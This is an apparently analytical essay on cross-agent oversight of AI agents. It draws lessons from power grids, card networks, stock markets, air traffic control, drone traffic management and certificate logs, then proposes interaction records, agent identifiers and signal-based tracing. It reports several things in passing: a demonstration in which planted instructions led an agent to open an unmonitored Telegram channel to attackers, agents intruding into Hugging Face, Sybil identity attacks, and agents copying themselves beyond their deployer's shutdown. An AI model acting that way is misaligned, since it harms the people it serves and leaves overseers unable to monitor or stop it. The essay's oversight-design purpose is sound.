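The 5% limit was also low for such a volatile market. Chinese shares had fallen that far on several days in 2015. In the US, when the S&P 500's 7% breaker stopped trading in March 2020, the index had not closed down that much since 2008. Chinese investors were also selling because they worried about a falling currency and the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, but the breaker gave them another reason to sell quickly.

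A circuit breaker therefore needs a measure of trouble across the whole system, limits suited to its normal behaviour, and someone with authority to stop every venue at once. If only one exchange had paused in March 2020, traders could have moved to another. Anyone designing a circuit breaker for AI agents would face the same problem.

### Who profits from the traffic

Visa earns fees on payments and loses business if people stop trusting cards, so it has a strong reason to fight fraud. It can also act quickly. It lowered the merchant limit from 2.2% to 1.5% less than a year after the new rules took effect, whereas the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) took twelve years to go from an SEC rule to a finished system.

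But Visa has little reason to stop a harm that doesn't drive customers away. Some of its fees rise with spending, so the heater spiral would slightly increase its revenue. It also sets its limits in discussion with the companies that bring it business. Before the programme took full effect, Visa raised the planned thresholds and reduced the fees while payment companies and their merchants were giving feedback. Some of this was fair, because Visa had also widened what the ratio counted, but the public had no comparable role.

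Visa can also exclude a business without a public hearing. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped handling payments on Pornhub within a week of a newspaper column about videos of child abuse on the site. The site then removed millions of videos from unverified users. Many people welcomed this, but a network could use the same power to harm a lawful business it finds embarrassing or a rival it wants to weaken. The US Justice Department sued Visa in 2024, alleging that it had used its contracts to keep merchants and banks from moving debit payments to competitors. Visa denies breaking the law.

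The SEC doesn't profit when people trade more. It has to publish proposed rules, consider comments and defend its decisions in court, where the brokers got the funding plan overturned. These protections are valuable, but they help explain why public oversight is slow. For over a decade, the SEC also left the CAT in the hands of exchanges, which do earn money from trading. FINRA complained that four exchange groups held 21 of the 27 votes on the committee running it and could impose costs on everyone else.

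Baronchelli argues that markets offer a good model for AI agents because different institutions hold different powers. In American share trading, exchanges can halt the market, the SEC can investigate and courts can overrule the SEC. In a card network, one company writes the rules, monitors compliance and sets the penalties, though courts can intervene if the company breaks the law.

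## How is authority divided in air traffic control?

Air traffic control divides authority mainly by how much time is left before two aircraft could collide, whereas American share trading divides it by function. A network manager works hours ahead, a controller minutes ahead, and a device in the cockpit seconds ahead.

Air traffic authorities split the sky into sectors. In each sector, a controller or a small team keeps aircraft apart, typically by at least five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically at cruising altitude. When an aircraft leaves the sector, the controller hands it over to the next sector's controller, so the crew always knows whose instructions to follow.

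A controller can't do much about a sector that is about to get too busy. If a sector can handle 40 aircraft an hour and airlines plan to send 55, a network manager has to delay some of them before they take off. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) fills this role for the United States from a command centre in Virginia, and Eurocontrol does so for most of Europe from Brussels.

The cockpit device is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). About once a second, it exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates the time until each is closest. If a collision looks likely, it instructs the pilots to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the devices coordinate by radio so that one crew climbs and the other descends. If both devices pick the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its choice,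 an arbitrary rule that works because every device uses it.

| Layer | Information | When it acts | Whom it can command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network manager | Flight plans, weather and expected traffic across a country or continent | Hours to minutes before take-off | Mainly flights that have not yet departed |
| Controller | Radar positions and flight plans for one sector | Minutes before a conflict | Every aircraft under control in that sector |
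| TCAS | Signals from nearby transponders | Roughly 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach | The pilots of its own aircraft |

TCAS can't detect aircraft that lack a working transponder, and it gives no climb or descend instructions close to the ground, where a descent could be fatal. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided at about 300 feet near Washington, killing 67 people. The airliner's TCAS had warned of traffic, but the plane was too low for it to issue an instruction.

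### How the United States got a single authority

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, and all 128 people aboard died. Both were outside controlled airspace, where pilots had to watch for other aircraft themselves. A controller in Salt Lake City had information that both aircraft expected to cross the same line at 21,000 feet at 10:31. He did not warn them because his duties did not include warning aircraft in uncontrolled airspace. Unlike in the Hugging Face case, the evidence was all in one place, but nobody was responsible for acting on it.

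Civil and military authorities also controlled their traffic separately. After military jets hit two more airliners in the spring of 1958, Congress created what is now the FAA and gave it authority over the airspace both used.

### Two opposite orders over Überlingen

TCAS exists because a single controller can still miss a conflict. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet toward the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official account by Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs the last minutes to the second.

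The control centre in Zurich handled this part of German airspace under an agreement between the Swiss and German services. Two controllers were on duty, but one had gone to rest, a habit that managers had tolerated for years. The other was working at two screens on two radio frequencies and giving most of his attention to a delayed Airbus. Technicians were changing the radar system, and he did not know that their work had switched off its visual conflict warning, much as FirstEnergy's operators did not know that their alarms had frozen.

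A controller in Karlsruhe got a warning 128 seconds before the collision. He tried to phone Zurich, but the direct lines were down. The lines came back less than a minute before the collision, and nobody in Zurich answered the calls that followed.

Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they began descending. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, and the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller had no display of the TCAS instructions. He repeated his instruction and turned back to the Airbus. When the Boeing's crew radioed that they were descending on a TCAS instruction, he did not hear them. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people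 died.

There was very little time to sort out the contradiction. The aircraft were crossing almost at right angles, with planned speeds of 463 and 470 knots (nautical miles per hour). Ignoring wind, the gap between them closed at about:

√(463² + 470²) ≈ 660 knots

Zurich had raised its minimum separation that night from five nautical miles to seven because of the technical work. Aircraft seven nautical miles apart and closing at 660 knots meet in 7 ÷ 660 hours, or about 38 seconds.

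### Which instruction comes first

The aircraft collided because both descended, the Tupolev on the controller's instruction and the Boeing on TCAS's. Either the controller's instruction or TCAS's could have prevented the collision on its own. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the time it hit the Boeing, so it would have passed underneath if the Boeing had stayed level. If the Tupolev had climbed instead, the Boeing would have passed underneath.

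The Tupolev's crew had some reason to follow the controller over TCAS. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and BFU found the international rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. There had also been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people aboard narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS.

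In October 2002 the German investigators recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller says. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets global aviation standards, has since adopted that rule, according to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a page on Code7700, a pilot's website. A pilot who receives a TCAS instruction must follow it at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must tell the controller. The controller must then not try to change that aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

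TCAS takes priority over the controller partly because its data is fresher and partly because it has coordinated with the device in the other aircraft. The controller may not know what instructions either crew has just received. But warnings that an aircraft is about to stall or hit the ground take priority over TCAS.

Two overseers who can command the same party need a fixed order of precedence that everyone knows beforehand, and this would apply to overseers of AI agents too. The power grid's rule of deferring to whichever coordinator sees an emergency would not have been enough at Überlingen, because the controller and TCAS had both detected one and given opposite instructions.

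The agreement that put Zurich in charge was also legally doubtful, so although everyone involved knew whom the pilots should call, it was much less clear who would be responsible for a mistake. In 2006 a court in Konstanz held Germany liable to the Tupolev's airline because Germany had never validly transferred control of the airspace to the Swiss company. Germany appealed.

### One network, 17 centres

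An order of precedence doesn't help much when a single fault disrupts many controllers at once. On 13 November 2026, a fault in an FAA communications network led the agency to stop departures across the United States. The stop lasted about five hours, according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reported that the fault disrupted communications at 17 centres. Konkel (2026) reported in *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* that more than 10,000 flights were late and that officials saw no sign of a cyberattack. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations that day, though it did not attribute all of them to the stop.

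Accounts of the ground stop's cause differ. The transportation secretary blamed a router that failed during routine maintenance (Boggs (2026), in *What caused the FAA ground stop?*). Sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot and a crash. The FAA attributed the stop to a flood of data from two sites (Halldale (2026), in *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*). These could all be part of one chain of events, but three days later officials were also still considering user error and a faulty installation.

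The centres had separate controllers and sectors but depended on the same network, which the division of authority alone would not reveal. The layers still limited the danger, because TCAS uses equipment on the aircraft and the FAA could stop more flights from taking off. Holding an aircraft on the ground is expensive but safe. Grid operators have no such option, because cutting off the electricity is the harm they are trying to prevent.

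### Drones without a controller

Controllers could not talk to thousands of delivery drones flying a few hundred feet up. Drone traffic management therefore relies on service companies that exchange their customers' flight plans. The government keeps its authority over the airspace but does not direct each drone. In the NASA trials described in *Strategic Deconfliction Performance TCL4*, operators share which blocks of airspace they intend to use, with start and end times, so that others can plan around them. Two operators can sometimes negotiate an overlap instead of replanning.

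In a common design, the service companies share an index of which company holds a plan for which area, so they don't need to pool everything in one database. A company adding a flight uses the index to find the others, fetches the details from them and checks for overlaps. The index rejects the new plan unless the company proves that it has the latest version of every relevant plan nearby. This prevents two companies from unknowingly approving overlapping flights at the same moment.

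The EU calls its version U-space. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) has applied since January 2023, but only in airspace that a member state designates. Suppose a pharmacy's drone has permission to cross a park at 10:02, and a restaurant that uses a different service company requests a route through the same spot at the same time. The restaurant's service company must reject the request and may offer another route or time. Special operations, such as medical flights, take priority. Otherwise the rule is first come, first served, which is simple but favors operators who book early.

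The United States still relies largely on waivers. According to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026), a service company needs an FAA letter of acceptance tied to specific waivers before it can serve drone operators. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* summarises the general rules the agency proposed in August 2025 for flights beyond the operator's sight. The table compares the proposal with U-space.

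| | EU U-space | US proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What operators share | Before each flight, the route and times, the drone's serial number and the operator's registration; during it, the drone's live position | Flight plans where the rules require conflict planning; a broadcast identity; reports to the FAA on flight hours, failures and security breaches |
| How conflicts are found | A certified service company checks each request against accepted flights | FAA-approved data service providers help keep drones apart; an operator may be its own provider |
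| Who may ground a flight | The service company can refuse, change or withdraw its authorisation | The FAA approves operators and their flying areas; for higher-risk operations, the operator's flight coordinator can also intervene |
| Crewed aircraft outside air traffic control | Must share their position with the service companies | May fly without broadcasting, but would often have to give way to drones |

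The American requirement to plan around other drones would cover controlled airspace and more densely populated areas, according to the consultancy TTP's interpretation in *FAA's BVLOS NPRM*. In U-space, nearly all drone flights need an authorisation, with exceptions for some very light drones and model aircraft clubs.

The European rules are vaguer about disputes between service companies. They require the companies to make "proper arrangements" for conflicting requests but leave the details to them. A national authority certifies each company, audits it and can suspend or revoke its certificate, but the companies decide on individual flights.

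In the United States, the most debated part of the proposal would give drones the right of way over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. More than half of about 3,100 comments discussed this, according to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that reopened the debate in January. Many objected that making crewed aircraft yield was impractical. A pilot without the right equipment may well not see a small drone in time. The FAA had considered making all low-flying aircraft broadcast but worried about the cost to their owners. Some commenters thought the drone companies should pay more of that cost.

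In *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, Ryan (2026) reported on 3 December that the final rule was due on 7 December. The White House had been reviewing it since 10 July. Ryan also cites a report by the Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor, that found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft will communicate and avoid collisions with each other.

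Commercial operations have started. In July 2024 the FAA allowed two competing delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to share airspace around Dallas by exchanging flight plans. This shows rivals can cooperate without a controller coordinating them, at least when there are few companies and the FAA has approved each one.

A flight plan is useful only if the drone follows it. *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM*, a NASA paper, calculates when drones stray from their plans too often for planning alone to meet a safety target. In those cases, operators need live monitoring that alerts others to the stray drone. The industry standard from ASTM (2021), a standards body, includes such a service and also covers monitoring how well flights follow their plans in aggregate. In U-space, each member state decides whether to require live monitoring.

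The exchange also covers only its participants. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other. The crane was not part of the exchange, and the first crash did not prevent the second.

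## Where do these comparisons hold for AI agents, and where do they fail?

The crane in Tolleson was an outsider to a system whose members need government approval. Most AI agents on the open internet could easily be outsiders, because anyone can run an agent without joining anything. The table compares agents with the five older systems on this and seven other points.

| | Power grids | Card networks | Stock markets | Piloted aviation | Drone traffic | AI agents |
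| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control of entry | Large plants need approval to connect | Banks need a licence and vet their merchants | Only registered firms trade directly | Authorities license pilots and certify aircraft | Authorities approve operators or service companies | Platforms can refuse agents; the open internet can't |
| Reliable identity | Fixed sites | Bank and merchant accounts | One code per customer across brokers | Registrations and transponders | Serial numbers or broadcast identities | Only for agents that enrol in a scheme |
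| Agreed measure of danger | Frequency, voltage and line loads | Fraud and dispute ratio | Price falls | Distance and time to closest approach | Overlapping flight plans | None that covers all interactions |
| Compulsory data | Live readings | Every payment on the network | Every order, by the next morning | Flight plans and positions in controlled airspace | Flight plans, and in some places live positions | Almost none about interactions |
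| Power to stop a participant | Coordinators can order plants to change output | Networks can charge or expel banks | Exchanges can halt trading; regulators can suspend firms | Controllers can hold aircraft on the ground | Service companies or authorities can refuse flights | Each company can stop only what it runs |
| Speed of trouble | Seconds to hours | Seconds to months | Milliseconds to minutes | Seconds to hours | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to weeks |
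| Borders | Agreements between neighbours | One network's contracts in many countries | Mostly national | Global standards, national enforcement | National or EU rules | Agents cross freely; no shared rules |
| Funding | Electricity bills | Fees on payments | Fees on trades | Taxes and charges on flights | Fees from operators | No dedicated source |

The speed of AI agents weakens these comparisons less than one might expect. Failures among agents can spread faster than people can intervene, as Reid and colleagues warn, but grid operators and stock exchanges already have this problem. Most agents are also much slower than a trading program, because a language model often takes seconds to choose an action. The lack of funding mostly follows from the lack of control over entry, since a body that has that control can usually charge its members.

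### Anyone can run an agent

Integrators can make demands because their members want to stay connected. A bank pays Visa's charges because it would lose far more by leaving the network. Nobody can expel an agent from the internet the way Visa can expel a bank, and a deployer who dislikes a registry's rules can ignore the registry.

The comparison is best limited to places that can refuse entry, such as online marketplaces and payment systems. That still covers a good deal. Reid and colleagues cite sellers' pricing agents on Amazon and the company Pactum's agents, which negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, although the suppliers are still human. Members who don't fully trust one another can also pool some data. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the international bank messaging network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customer data.

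*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes "agent channels", which would separate agents' traffic from other traffic on an open-web service such as Airbnb. The service could then set conditions for using the channel, though an agent that doesn't identify itself as one could still use the interface meant for humans.

Agents can also communicate outside the channels a platform monitors. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which researchers at Zenity Labs planted instructions that made an agent open a new chat connection. The agent then answered messages from the attackers' bot over Telegram, and a platform that monitored only its own channels would have missed the conversation. Licensed systems have similar gaps, such as Spain's unmonitored rooftop solar, but a grid operator can at least estimate how much unmonitored solar there is.

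Confining the comparison also leaves out intrusions like the one at Hugging Face. An agent that breaks in hasn't accepted anyone's conditions of entry.

### No common measure of danger

A power grid has a shared frequency that changes when something goes wrong, but AI agents buy, bargain, write code and answer customers, and no single quantity changes when these activities go wrong together.

This is right about agents in general, but it overstates how well the older systems work. Grid frequency gave no useful warning in Ohio or Spain, and Visa's ratio would miss the heater spiral. Each measure suits a particular kind of harm, and people often chose it after that harm had happened.

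The overseer of a single marketplace could choose measures in the same way. Reid and colleagues imagine shopping agents that all switch their users to whichever energy supplier is cheapest. The supplier responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents all move to another, and the cycle repeats. A sudden rise in the rate of switching would be a reasonable warning sign. If 1% of customers normally switch in a day and 20% switch within an hour one morning, somebody should investigate, even if every switch saved the customer money.

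Some harms still have no obvious measure. In the experiment where groups of agents settled on a letter, nobody could say which letter they should have chosen, so no threshold could have been set to detect a wrong result. An overseer could measure how uniform the agents' choices had become, but uniformity is often useful, so it would not by itself indicate harm.

### Copies, new names and foreign servers

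A deployer can very cheaply turn one agent into a thousand overnight or relaunch it abroad under another name, which no operator could do with a power station. Reid and colleagues describe one way to exploit this, called a Sybil attack, in which a single agent registers many identities that vouch for one another. A reputation system that counts endorsements would rate the agent as a popular trading partner, and banning one of its identities would achieve little.

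Card networks and stock markets already trace multiple accounts to a single owner. Mastercard's list of dropped merchants would be useless if it recorded card terminals instead of merchants. An overseer could likewise apply bans and limits to the deployer, so that a thousand copies of an agent count as one participant. Reid and colleagues suggest tying each agent to an accountable person for this reason, but they concede that the usual identity checks, such as official documents or phone numbers, are hard to scale. Tracing an agent to its deployer also helps little if the agent has started copying itself and the deployer can no longer shut it down.

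Oversight is harder across borders. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz suggest shipping as a model, because ships broadcast their position and speed as they travel between countries, under a shared body of maritime law. The comparison is attractive because no single authority runs the oceans. Unlike an AI agent, though, a ship can't be copied, and it must eventually dock at a port, where officials can inspect it.

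Unlike a ship, an AI agent never has to dock. The nearest equivalent is when it requests something from a marketplace, bank or website that can require a credential. A country can make businesses in its territory check agents' credentials, wherever the agents come from, but it has no similar power over two foreign agents that deal only with each other.

### Certificate Transparency

Some internet institutions work without licensing everyone, and they are a better guide to open environments. One deals with website certificates, which tie a website's address to a cryptographic key so that a browser can confirm it has reached the real site. Organisations called certificate authorities issue the certificates.

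In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), a post by a web infrastructure company, credits that attack with prompting a system called Certificate Transparency. The system doesn't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but it makes the certificate easier to find. The Certificate Transparency project describes the steps:

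1. A website's owner asks an authority for a certificate, and the authority checks that the owner controls the address.
2. The authority prepares a draft that browsers will reject and sends it to several public logs.
3. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours.
4. The authority puts the timestamps into the finished certificate and gives it to the owner.
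5. When someone visits the site, the browser checks the timestamps and refuses a certificate that lacks them.
6. Independent monitors read the logs and alert owners to certificates for their addresses.

Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two logs if a certificate lasts up to 180 days and from three if it lasts longer. At least two different operators must run those logs.

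A log's operator can add certificates but can't quietly remove or alter one. The log turns each certificate into a hash, a short string that changes completely if the certificate changes. It then combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left. For four certificates a, b, c and d, where H is the hash function:

root = H(H(H(a), H(b)), H(H(c), H(d)))

The log's operator signs the root. Changing an old certificate would produce a different root from the one outsiders already hold. To prove that a is in the log, the operator only has to supply H(b) and the combined hash of c and d. The proof stays short as the log grows, with about 30 hashes for a billion certificates, because 2³⁰ is roughly a billion.

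Anyone may run a website or a monitor, but the system depends on a few gatekeepers. Under Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, a log must pass an application process before the browser recognises it. Browser makers can also exclude certificate authorities. Cloudflare reported that Chrome and Mozilla decided to stop trusting certificates that Entrust issued after November 2024 because of concerns about its compliance with security standards.

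AI agents have no equivalent of the browser. The marketplaces, websites and tool servers that agents contact could refuse any agent whose identifier was not in a public log. But these services far outnumber browser makers, and the first to refuse might lose business to the others.

A public log also helps only if someone reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that helps devices find websites, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said they were for internal testing. Cloudflare runs a monitor that alerts customers to certificates issued without their permission, but it missed all 12. The monitor did not cover numerical addresses, and it produced so many alerts that staff could not review them all. Outsiders reported the certificates in September 2025, more than 18 months after Fina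 issued the first one. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them, and it has since reduced the number of alerts by filtering out certificates it manages itself, according to its *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*.

The outsiders were also lucky that Fina had used the logs, because most software that connects to 1.1.1.1 doesn't check whether a certificate has been logged. DigiCert, a certificate authority that Chrome trusts, explains that Chrome now requires such authorities to log every certificate. That rule would not have applied to Fina, because Chrome did not trust it by default. Google (2026) is developing a new type of certificate with other organisations, and SecurityWeek reports that an authority will be unable to issue one without adding it to a public record. Anyone designing agent identifiers could build in the same requirement from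 the start.

Certificate Transparency has a more basic limit as a model for watching behaviour. A certificate is short and public, and the website's owner knows whether they asked for it. A similar log of agent identifiers would let a retailer spot an agent falsely registered in its name, but not detect that its own agent was helping to push up prices. Logging the interactions themselves would expose trade secrets and private messages, and often nobody could recognise a bad entry at a glance.

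### Let's Encrypt

Reid and colleagues name Let's Encrypt as the closest analogue to what agent identity needs. The non-profit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) runs this certificate authority, which issues certificates free and automatically. When Let's Encrypt started in 2015, 39% of page loads were encrypted. ISRG (2025) reports that the share is now over 95% in many parts of the world, and claims only part of the credit for the increase. Let's Encrypt served 762 million websites in 2025, up from 492 million a year earlier.

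It did this without compulsory fees. Sponsorships, grants and donations provided 87% of ISRG's income in the first ten months of 2025, and ISRG has announced €1 million from the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body. A free issuer of agent identifiers could probably raise money the same way.

Let's Encrypt is cheap partly because it checks so little. Software can quickly confirm that someone controls a web address, but this doesn't establish who they are or whether their site is honest. An equivalent for agents could cover a huge number of them, but a fraudster could still collect one identifier for every address they owned. To prevent such Sybil attacks, the issuer would have to find out who was behind each agent, which is expensive.

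*The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* (Aas, 2015), which set out the policy of the new certificate authority Let's Encrypt, argued that issuers are also poorly placed to police sites. An issuer can't keep track of what a site does after it gets a certificate. A fraudster refused by one authority may get a certificate from another, so the least careful authority sets the standard. Mistakes would take honest sites offline. Let's Encrypt did check applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites, but stopped in January 2019. An issuer of agent identifiers would find policing even harder, because an agent can behave differently with every customer.

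Privacy is a further problem. Until August 2025, browsers could check with Let's Encrypt whether a certificate was still valid. Let's Encrypt received more than four billion of these requests a day, and each one revealed which site someone was visiting. ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt, didn't keep the data and shut the service down to protect people's privacy. A similar service for agents would reveal which agents were dealing with one another, and a cross-agent overseer would want that same information.

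Short-lived credentials reduce the need for such a service, because a bad one soon expires. Reid and colleagues doubt they suit long-running agents. But websites run for years, and Let's Encrypt already offers six-day certificates that renew automatically, so this problem looks solvable.

### Incident response teams

In November 1988 a self-copying program infected up to 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that no organisation was responsible for the internet as a whole. Each site looked after its own computers, and people struggled to warn other sites and distribute repairs. Removing the program took about two days at most sites, and university experts did most of the work.

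Government agencies and other groups then created emergency response centres. GAO wanted more than this and recommended an interagency group to set security policy for the whole internet.

Incident response teams now work inside governments and companies, and some serve the users of a single product. Experts convened by the Internet Governance Forum, a UN discussion forum, described each team as autonomous and thought cooperation between teams should be voluntary and based on trust. *Expectations for Computer Security Incident Response* (Brownlee and Guttman, 1998) advises teams to publish whom they serve, what authority they have and how they share information.

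If Hugging Face and OpenAI had both reported to a team like this in July 2026, it might have matched their evidence in less than nine days. Companies could set up such a team for agent incidents without controlling who runs an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes letting both agents and people file reports.

But a response team can act only once somebody notices a problem. People noticed the 1988 program because it clogged their computers, but they might never notice prices that were 20% too high. A team may also have no power over outsiders. Reid and colleagues add that operators who wanted to halt agents on several platforms at once would have no forum in which to agree on it and no legal protection if they went ahead.

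### What carries over

Most of what integrators do could carry over to federated settings, because members must accept conditions to join. A marketplace could require sellers to identify the deployer behind each agent and to supply data before anyone suspects a problem, as grid coordinators do, and it could suspend those who refuse. But it would have to choose its own measures of danger, and it would see only its own trade. If the forty heater retailers were spread over three marketplaces, each would have only part of the record, much as American stock exchanges did in 2010.

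Open environments can borrow only the measures that work without everyone joining. These include public logs of agent identifiers, free and automatic issuing of those identifiers, voluntary response teams, and businesses choosing to refuse agents that lack an identifier. Such measures would make it easier to find the deployer behind an agent and to warn other companies, but nobody could force every deployer to hand over data or stop its agents.

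Outsiders can still monitor behaviour that is public. Anyone could collect heater prices from the forty retailers' websites and publish a warning within days, but they would then need to find an authority willing to act on it.

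## What data would an overseer need, and what could it detect?

Anyone can look up heater prices, but only the companies involved have logs of most dealings between agents. A cross-agent overseer would do better to start with a short record of each interaction, about as detailed as a line on a phone bill, than with the full logs. Those would be enormous and full of private messages, and most would never matter.

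### Seven fields

Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent orders 50 heaters from a wholesaler's sales agent. Both deployers would file the same seven facts about the order. No law or standard prescribes this record today, and it is only a sketch of the minimum an overseer could work with.

| Field | Retailer's entry | What it helps reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 10:02:07 on 5 December | Who acted first, and whether many agents acted at once |
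| Agent identifier | Agent 4471 | One agent causing trouble at several companies |
| Deployer | The retailer | Many agents that share an owner |
| Counterparty | The wholesaler's agent 902 | The route by which malicious instructions spread |
| Type of action | Order | A surge in one activity, such as switching energy supplier |
| Value | €2,000 | Spiralling prices, or money flowing to one place |
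| Parent task | Task 88 | Parts of one job that several agents carried out |

Timestamps are useful only if the clocks agree. If the wholesaler's clock runs two seconds slow, its agent may appear to have accepted the order before the retailer's agent placed it. The deployer field links a company's agents, as customer codes link a trader's accounts in the Consolidated Audit Trail.

The parent task is probably the hardest field to fill in, because every agent that receives part of the work would have to copy the original task number into its own records. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives an example of why this is worth doing. A general support agent passes a customer to a technical agent, which passes the customer to an account agent. The customer then goes back to the technical agent and again to the account agent. Monitoring of the account agents shows normal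 performance, and only the joined records show that the customer dealt with an agent five times about one problem.

Stein wants monitoring to move from counting tools to measuring what agents do, including their payments. One of his open questions is how concentrated agents' transfers can become before one failure sets off others. An overseer could start answering it with just the counterparty and value fields.

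An overseer would need more than seven fields to detect some harms. To show that people with weaker agents get worse deals, it would have to know which model each agent uses. This rarely changes, so it could go in a register of agents instead of every record. To tell whether high prices reflect high costs, the overseer would also need the sellers' costs.

An incomplete record can also help. In July, Hugging Face could have filed the times and types of the intruder's actions and left the deployer field blank. If OpenAI had been filing records of its agents' outside connections, an overseer could have matched the two sets of records by time and counterparty. It is doubtful that OpenAI's records would have included these connections, because a deployer's records omit whatever the deployer doesn't notice, and OpenAI did not know that its agents were breaking into another company.

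### What to send and what to keep

An overseer could receive these records automatically, but the content of the interactions should usually stay with whoever already holds it. Content includes the messages agents exchange, their instructions and any written reasoning. The overseer would request content only when a record or a complaint gave it a reason to.

An overseer can get the content of an interaction only if somebody has kept it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that some model providers promise business customers not to log the model's inputs and outputs. Google's version allowed it to keep logs for 72 hours. In the Hugging Face case, nine days passed before anyone matched the two companies' evidence, so logs kept for only 72 hours would have been gone. Chan and colleagues also note that some harms appear long after an agent has finished its work,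 which is a reason to keep logs much longer. A reasonable compromise might be to delete content quickly by default, but let the overseer order a company to preserve it as soon as something looks wrong.

Companies also need a reason to trust each other's logs. Reid and colleagues suggest that each company sign the part of a shared log that covers its own agents, with a cryptographic mark that anyone can check. This commits the company to one version of events, so it can't quietly change its account after a dispute begins. The signature doesn't prove that a logged action happened.

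Incident reports would cover what the records leave out. A customer who receives threatening messages from a sales agent can describe them, but the record would show only "message" and a time. Reid and colleagues would require members of a shared platform to report incidents to one another, because otherwise each company may have to discover a spreading problem on its own.

### Agent identifiers

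The records are of little use unless the overseer knows which agent did what. An agent identifier is a credential that lets others recognise an agent and, in some designs, trace it to a responsible person or organisation. Chan and colleagues let the designer choose which of an agent's outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it points to a particular agent or shows only that some agent was involved. When an agent requests a bank transfer, for example, the identifier could be a line in the request that the bank can see but the recipient of the money can't.

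The identifier can also lead to what Chan and colleagues call an agent card, which might list the agent's underlying model, tools, permissions and responsible people. A regulator who received several complaints about a scam could look up the card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, which Chan and others published the following year, separates an agent's identifier from the legal identity behind it. Somebody first checks who the person or company is, then links that identity to the agent. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private unless there is a good reason to release it, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. The paper also proposes giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier, because two copies may have different users and behave differently.

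Identifiers also have drawbacks. Someone who steals one can make an innocent deployer look guilty. If activity logs leak, attackers can see which agents are worth targeting and which services they use. Less anonymity could also discourage whistleblowers. An identifier is useless to a company whose systems don't recognise it, so early adopters benefit little.

People can also trust an official-looking credential too much. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices but often did not check them. A 2009 study found that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

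### Tracing an agent that has no identifier

Chocron and colleagues have a way to trace an agent without an identifier if it uses a model hosted by someone else. They show the agent something that will then appear in the provider's logs, to link what the victim sees to the provider's account records.

1. An authorised party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive signal in something the agent will read. In a support chat, this could be a made-up reference code.
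2. The authorised party notes when the agent reads it.
3. It sends the signal and a narrow time window to the model providers.
4. Each provider searches its logs from that window for sessions in which the model received the signal.
5. A provider that finds a match can investigate, warn or suspend the customer, or hand over the customer's details through the usual legal process.

The authorised party can easily reach an agent that answers messages. Reaching one that chooses its own targets is harder, because the party has to guess where the agent will go next and put the signal there first. If the guess is wrong, the party detects nothing, but it also doesn't accuse anyone wrongly.

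In the tests, the researchers recovered every exact reference code that they put into a conversation. The main difficulty was getting a code to the model, because many agents strip down or summarise a web page before the model sees it. When another language model extracted the page's content first, codes in the better positions on the page still got through more than 60% of the time.

Ordinary processing, such as speech recognition, can also garble a code. The researchers therefore tested a second kind of signal, which combines several features of meaning or style, such as a caller's mood and choice of topic. Each feature is common, but the combination is rare within a short time window. The provider uses a trained classifier to count how many of the chosen features appear in each session. The table gives results with five features.

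| Setting | Features that had to match | Marked cases found | Unmarked cases wrongly matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
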